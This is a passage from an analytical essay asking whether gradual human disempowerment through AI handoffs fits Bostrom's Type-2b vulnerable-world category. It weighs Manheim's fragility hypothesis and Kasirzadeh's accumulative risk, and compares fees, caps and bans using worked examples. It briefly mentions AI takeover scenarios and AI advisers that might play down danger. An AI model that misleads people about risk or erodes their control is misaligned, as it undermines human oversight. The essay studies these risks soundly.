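Capable AI might instead help people control the process. A critical forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that governments can regulate the companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn leaders of what was coming. The leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma.

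For example, if one of the two clothing companies automates, it gains £2 million that year, but its rival then automates too, and from then on each earns £1 million a year less than if both had kept their buyers. Holding back is therefore worthwhile for a company that values a pound of profit in any year at more than two-thirds of a pound the year before, as most companies presumably would.

This works only if each company quickly notices what the other has done, and if moving first doesn't bring a permanent lead. It also becomes harder with more parties. If each party to an agreement has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking it in any year, two parties will both keep it in 98 per cent of years, but a thousand will all keep it in fewer than one year in 20,000. Repeated dealings are therefore a better reason for optimism about a few governments than about thousands of firms, although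 governments could still regulate the firms.

The post also argues that because the process is gradual, people can respond to problems as they emerge, with AI's help and a better understanding of them. In the example with the cap, this would work if they acted before the 500th handoff. The writer even thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from AI that really served people, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and such AI could increase people's effective control. But the post also suggests that with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, many people might come to prefer AI that played down the danger, and few would take the truthful advice that was still available.

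Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, says the crux for him is whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also rush to commit themselves to positions they couldn't abandon, or the states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless. He isn't certain which would happen, and thinks much depends on how hard it is to coordinate. People may be fine if it is easy, but otherwise they might walk into a trap "with eyes wide open".

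In that case, better advice would change the type of vulnerability without removing it. If AI advisers told everyone how much harm the handoffs do and people believed them, the danger would no longer be hidden, so Type-0 would not apply. But if agreement were still too hard to reach, the vulnerability would be Type-2b, because thousands of firms would keep handing over tasks even though everyone understood the danger.

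## Whether a new category is needed and what it would change

Type-2b suits AI handoffs better than Bostrom's other types do, but "slightly damaging" is a poor description of the early, useful handoffs. One could keep the definition and read it generously, reword it so that an act need only contribute to the disaster, divide the category by whether acts do harm when people perform them, or add a fifth type. The choice matters only if it changes what would prevent the disaster. Bostrom lends this test some support when he says that the changes needed to make the world safe depend on the specifics of the vulnerability. His own types mostly do call for different measures. For example, preventing disaster from "easy nukes" would require police who could stop almost every individual, while preventing it where a first strike is safe would require an authority that could restrain states.

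### Keeping or rewording Type-2b

If the definition stays as it is, nobody has to agree on a new one. Firms need a collective limit both in case A, where every handoff is harmful, and in case B, where the damage grows as more firms automate. But a reader who takes the definition literally will look for damage in the first few handoffs, find almost none, and conclude there is no Type-2b problem. Another reader might assume that every handoff must be damaging and try to stop them all.

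The definition could be reworded to refer to a great many actors with incentives to do something that "contributes slightly" to devastation. The change would be small, since Bostrom uses that phrase just before the formal definition. The new wording would cover firms that hand over tasks when the total is already certain to pass a threshold, even though no single firm makes a difference.

The new wording would also give regulators less information. If each act is damaging, a regulator can reasonably discourage it from the start, but if it only contributes to damage, the right response might be to tax it, limit it or even welcome it at first. The regulator would also have to decide which uses of AI contribute at all. For example, a trade union's use of AI to read an employer's accounts may not contribute.

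### Manheim's fifth possibility

In *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), Manheim proposed a fifth possibility in addition to Bostrom's four types, and he developed it in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020). Under this hypothesis, even if people never drew a black ball from Bostrom's urn, the white and grey balls would make civilization more fragile as they accumulated, and it would eventually collapse unless strong forces counteracted the trend.

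The reason is that technologies come to depend on one another. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from the neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and software on distant servers. Manheim gives a basic formula for a system that needs all of its *N* components, where component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ:

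chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a farm that needs three components has a 3 per cent chance of failing that year, and a farm that needs a hundred has a 63 per cent chance.

The full hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim names three assumptions and says the hypothesis fails if any is false. The first is that new technology keeps trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport. The second is that economic growth does not make resources so abundant that people can easily afford robust systems. The third is that weaknesses stay hard to spot, since engineers who could anticipate each failure could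 guard against it without building general resilience.

A failure becomes a collapse only if further conditions hold. People must be unable to return to simpler systems, perhaps because the workers who knew the old methods have left. Failures must be rare enough that systems become too complex to maintain or replace before anything goes badly wrong. Failures must also either spread from one system to another or strike many at once through a shared weak point. Carmakers discovered such a weak point after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, when they learned that all their metallic paint suppliers got pigment from a single factory.

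Moderate spending on safety can increase the danger. It makes small failures less frequent, so people have fewer chances to notice weaknesses, and the systems grow more complicated before the next failure.

Manheim calls fragility a fifth possibility but also "a subclass or example" of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. These descriptions are compatible because the vulnerable world hypothesis is broader than Bostrom's four types, so fragility could be a fifth way for it to be true.

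Manheim's explanation of why people let fragility grow is very close to Type-2b, however. A firm that fails can lose no more than its own value, but its failure also disrupts others, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for everyone. Manheim compares this with Bostrom's example of climate change, and in his earlier version he calls complexity an economic "bad" that people produce too much of "without intervention". Fragility may therefore differ from Type-2b in how the harm happens, but the incentives are the same.

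A new category would change which policies to recommend. Manheim agrees with Bostrom that restricting technology and governing it globally would plausibly help. But he thinks preventive policing and narrowing the range of people's motives would not, because well-meaning people create fragility too. He instead wants research funders to invest explicitly in technologies that make systems more resilient.

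### Systems that work but that nobody controls

Gradual disempowerment resembles a fragile world because, in both, useful steps add up to something hard to reverse. Handing tasks to AI can also make society more fragile. Manheim notes that people in organisations compensate for some weaknesses in their technology, and that automation increasingly leaves these people out. He cites the security analyst Richard Danzig, who argues that competition makes this loss of human involvement unavoidable.

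However, a fragile system does damage when it breaks, whereas people could lose control of a system that works perfectly. Suppose a benefits office relies on one AI supplier, which has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the office adds an independent supplier that is just as reliable, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04 per cent. This protects claimants better from a breakdown, but the second supplier adds no caseworkers who could object to a ruinous rule. The office also has less reason to train any, because it no longer needs them even in an emergency. Keeping some trained caseworkers instead would help with both problems.

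A breakdown could even help people regain control if it forced the office to hire staff again. But Sienicki and Sienicki observe that gradual disempowerment may involve accumulated dependence instead of a single decisive incident, so there may never be a collapse to prompt rehiring. Manheim's category therefore describes the buildup of danger better than the eventual loss.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a different distinction, between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. The usual picture of an AI catastrophe is decisive: abrupt and large-scale, as when a superintelligent system takes over. In the accumulative alternative, less severe disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

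Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and job losses. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer trust one another or their governments can't agree on a response. Riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The effects that accumulate in this scenario are mostly harmful. A deepfake that deceives voters or a hacked refrigerator that exposes its owner to identity theft is "slightly damaging" in a way that an official's checked summary isn't. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. But some of the harm comes from criminals and terrorists, while Type-2b depends on incentives that appeal to ordinary people. Her scenario also ends with a shock, as Manheim's does, so neither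 describes benefits that add up to a loss of control without one.

The distinction still changes what people should do. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector, share data and detect when the combined disruptions are approaching a critical threshold. But her two types describe how a catastrophe comes about, while Bostrom's describe who causes it and why, so a slow accumulation could be caused by a few governments or by millions of firms.

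Gradual disempowerment may also fit a category in Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy of existential risks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the taxonomy included a risk in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. The taxonomy sorts risks by outcome, so it doesn't settle how to classify the actions that lead to those outcomes.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each risk by several attributes, rather than placing it in one exclusive category, and attaches remedies to those attributes. If the harm falls on outsiders, one suggested remedy is mechanism design, which means writing rules under which self-interested choices produce a good result for the group. If the harm grows through feedback or interactions, one suggestion is that regulators focus on the structural constraints and dependencies that prevent harm.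 Case B would then need no new name, because it could be described as having both attributes, while case A has only the first.

### Fees, caps and bans

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing and global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two. For a Type-2b problem such as extreme global warming, an effective global institution could compel every state to do its part. He doesn't discuss what rule such an institution should impose, and the difference between cases A and B matters for that choice.

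In case A, each handoff earns a firm 10 and costs the group 15, so a ban is best. A ban saves the firms the 5,000 they would otherwise lose, as would any flat fee a little above 10. In case B, a ban also prevents the loss, but the firms miss out on the 1,667 they would gain from the first 333 handoffs.

A flat fee doesn't solve this. The thousand firms in case B are identical, and each gains almost exactly 10 from its handoff however many others have already made theirs, so they all respond to a fee in the same way. A yearly fee of 9 stops none of them, and a fee of 11 stops all of them. A fee in between could in theory halt the process at the 333rd handoff, but it would fail if set half a per cent too high or too low. The table counts fees as money that stays within the group.

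| Rule in case B | Handoffs | Firms' total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, or a flat fee of 9 | 1,000 | −5,000 |
| A ban, or a flat fee of 11 | 0 | 0 |
| A cap at 333 | 333 | +1,667 |
| A cap at 200 | 200 | +1,400 |
| A cap at 466 | 466 | +1,403 |

A cap works much better, and it secures most of the gain even if the government sets it quite inaccurately. A fee could match it only if the fee rose as more firms made handoffs. If every firm that had made a handoff paid a yearly fee equal to the harm added by the latest handoff, the fee would start at almost nothing and reach about 10 near the 333rd handoff, when the remaining firms would no longer find a handoff worthwhile.

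The flat fee fails because the firms are identical. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas modeled firms whose automation reduces one another's sales. Of the remedies they tested, only a tax on automation removed the excess automation. Economists call a tax Pigouvian when it equals the harm an act does to others. In the example with seven firms, each automated task costs each of the other six firms 0.05 in lost sales, so the tax would be 0.30. A firm would then automate 35 tasks instead of 65, because the tax makes the harder tasks unprofitable to automate.

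Universal basic income, retraining, taxes on capital income, shares for workers and private bargaining between firms all failed to remove the excess automation. A basic income, for example, pays people after they lose work but doesn't make automating the next task less profitable for the firm. The 0.30 tax covers only lost sales. A tax that also had to protect workers' leverage would need to be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

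A fee can beat a cap if some firms gain more from a handoff than others. Suppose that in case B the gain ranged evenly from 0 to 20 across the thousand firms, still averaging 10. With a flat fee of 12, only the 400 firms that gained most would still make the handoff, and the group would be about 4,000 better off. A lottery for 400 permits would leave the group only 1,600 better off, because many permits would go to firms that gained little from them. Auctioning the permits would also get them to the firms that gained most.

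The auction would also make a cap fairer. Under the cap at 333 with identical firms, each permit holder gains about 8.34, while each of the 667 firms without a permit loses 1.66 from the permit holders' handoffs, so those firms have good reason to oppose the cap. If the government auctioned the permits for almost 10 each and divided the money equally among all 1,000 firms, each firm would end up about 1.67 better off.

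Any of these rules requires somebody to count handoffs, which is harder than counting tonnes of carbon dioxide. A company could replace six buyers with one AI system or with six, or could keep one buyer to approve the system's choices. It may be easier to count the people who remain. For example, a rule that a benefits office must employ at least 50 qualified caseworkers would in effect cap handoffs.

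### Asking people to hold back

A ban is easier to defend when the act it forbids is harmful. In case A, a government can truthfully tell the first firm that its handoff harms others more than it benefits the firm. In case B, the government would be asking the first firm to give up 10 a year to spare everyone else a total of about 0.015. If the firm's AI also lowered prices, the ban would hurt customers too. The government's only good reason for the ban would be a prediction about what other firms would do later.

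The 334th firm's handoff would do slightly more harm than good, but the same is now true of every earlier handoff still in place, and 333 of the firm's rivals are profiting from theirs. An appeal to conscience therefore gives the early firms little reason to hold back and can seem unfair to the later ones.

Even so, altruism might work better in case B than in case A, because growing harm eventually becomes large enough to matter even to people who care only moderately about others, provided they can see it. Suppose every firm gives harm to others half the weight it gives its own profit. In case A the harm of 15 counts as about 7.5, still less than the gain of 10, so all the firms go ahead and lose 5,000. In case B the firms stop near the 667th handoff, when the added harm reaches 20 and counts as about 10, and they end up roughly where they started.

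Bostrom doubts that anyone could make the world's population much more altruistic, because advertisers, religious organisations, schools and social movements already compete to shape what people want. Scrupulous firms may also lose customers to less scrupulous rivals. Conscience could still make people more willing to vote for a cap, which would bind those rivals too.

### When nobody knows the limit

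Case B assumes that everyone can see the damage grow. If the damage arrives all at once, a mistake in setting the cap matters much more. Suppose, as in one version of case C, that the firms lose 15,000 when handoffs reach a threshold somewhere between 900 and 1,000. A cap at 899 is safe and leaves them 8,990 better off. A cap at 950 has about an even chance of being too high, and leaves them only about 1,900 better off on average.

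People might restrain themselves without a cap if they knew where the threshold was. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains how a known threshold can turn climate negotiations, which economists usually depict as a prisoner's dilemma, into a coordination game. If a large emitter is confident that enough others will cut their emissions, it has a selfish reason to cut its own, because its cuts can avert the catastrophe.

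The same would be true of the thousand firms if everyone knew that the 900th handoff would trigger the loss. Once 899 firms had handed off tasks, the next would gain 10 by doing so but lose 15 as its share of the damage, so it would hold back. But if it expected a hundred others to go ahead anyway, holding back would achieve nothing, so it would join them. Both outcomes are stable, and the firms need enough trust to reach the better one.

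*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied this problem with an experiment. Players tended to cooperate when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty causes this collapse. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the follow-up's design in detail.

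In the follow-up, players were in groups of ten. Each had €20 to keep and €11 to spend on preventing a disaster, by buying up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each player lost €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of five versions, which differed only in what the players knew about the threshold.

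We can work out from the design when a selfish player should buy one more €1 chip. Cheap chips alone can't bring the total above 100. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 145 and 155, a chip bought within that range raises the chance of safety by about 10 percentage points. Ten percent of €15 is €1.50, so with the €0.05 payment the chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer. If the range is 140 to 160, the same chip is worth only €0.80, less than it costs.

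| Threshold | Worth of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Even in the widest range, each chip was worth €2 to the group, so the players would have done best to buy every chip. They failed because each player received only a tenth of that benefit.

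Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help a group that starts out uncertain about where a threshold lies. They divided 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds the players could pay into a common account, and they lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if the final total was below the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

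Nine of the ten fully informed groups paid enough to meet a threshold of $120, compared with three of the ten that stayed uncertain. Only four groups met it with the wide warning. Seven did with the narrow warning, but with so few groups the difference from three could be chance. Stronger evidence is that groups given the narrow warning paid significantly more in the second half of the game than groups given none. Only two of the ten narrow-warning groups reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety for $22 per person.

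These were small groups playing for modest sums, and thousands of firms would probably find it harder to trust one another. Knowledge about delegation is also far less precise than the narrow warning, since nobody can say within 10 per cent how much delegation is too much, or even whether there is a threshold. Kasirzadeh's monitoring bodies would be useful for other reasons, but on this evidence a vague announcement that danger was near would not by itself stop many firms.

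Larger stakes may not deter a selfish person when each act is very unlikely to trigger the disaster. Suppose someone would gain 1 per cent of a year's income by acting, but lose half a year's income if the act triggered a disaster. They would hold back only if the chance of triggering it was above one in 50. If the threshold is equally likely to fall on any of a million acts, the chance is one in a million, so they would still act.

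Hurlstone and colleagues report earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when there is no threshold. They also describe an experiment in which groups that had to meet a target halfway through were modestly more likely to meet the final one. This suggests setting limits on delegation in stages. But when the threshold is uncertain, players tend to pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge, so firms would probably exceed voluntary limits. A legal limit well below the likely danger would instead give each firm a definite number to stay under and a penalty for exceeding it.

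### Dividing the category or adding to it

On the practical test, dividing Type-2b is better than keeping it whole. If acts are harmful from the start, a ban or a flat fee can work and a moral appeal is honest. If the harm appears only as acts accumulate, people need a cap or a rising fee, and must accept limits on acts that are still doing good. But the division splits a single process. The first handoff in case B would be on one side when one firm makes it and on the other by the time every firm has followed. Bostrom's variation on global warming, in which gases build up almost harmlessly before temperatures shoot up, would be just as hard to place. It would be more accurate to reword the definition so that acts need only contribute to the harm, and then state separately how the harm grows and how much people know about it.

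A fifth type for acts that do no harm at the time would fit poorly with Bostrom's other types, which he distinguishes mainly by who can cause devastation and what leads them to do it. Acts can combine to cause greater harm in more than one of those types. For example, half a dozen regimes that jointly reach the threshold for devastation would still be a Type-2a case, even if no single regime's acts were enough.

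A better argument for a new category concerns who enforces the remedy. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. He doesn't recommend this, and he acknowledges that a world government could fall under the control of a pernicious ideology. But an unaccountable superpower could still prevent extreme global warming, because limiting emissions has the same effect on the climate whoever does it.

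The same superpower could cap the number of handoffs and leave people with no more influence than if it had done nothing. Preventing gradual disempowerment requires an authority that is strong enough to restrain firms and states but that the public can still overrule or replace. Preventing pollution doesn't require the public to keep that control. The extra requirement arises because people stand to lose their influence, so it would apply even if every handoff did obvious harm from the start. A category based on this requirement would include anything that weakens people's ability to correct their institutions, whether the cause was many firms or a few rulers. It would therefore overlap with both Type-2a and Type-2b rather than form a separate fifth type.
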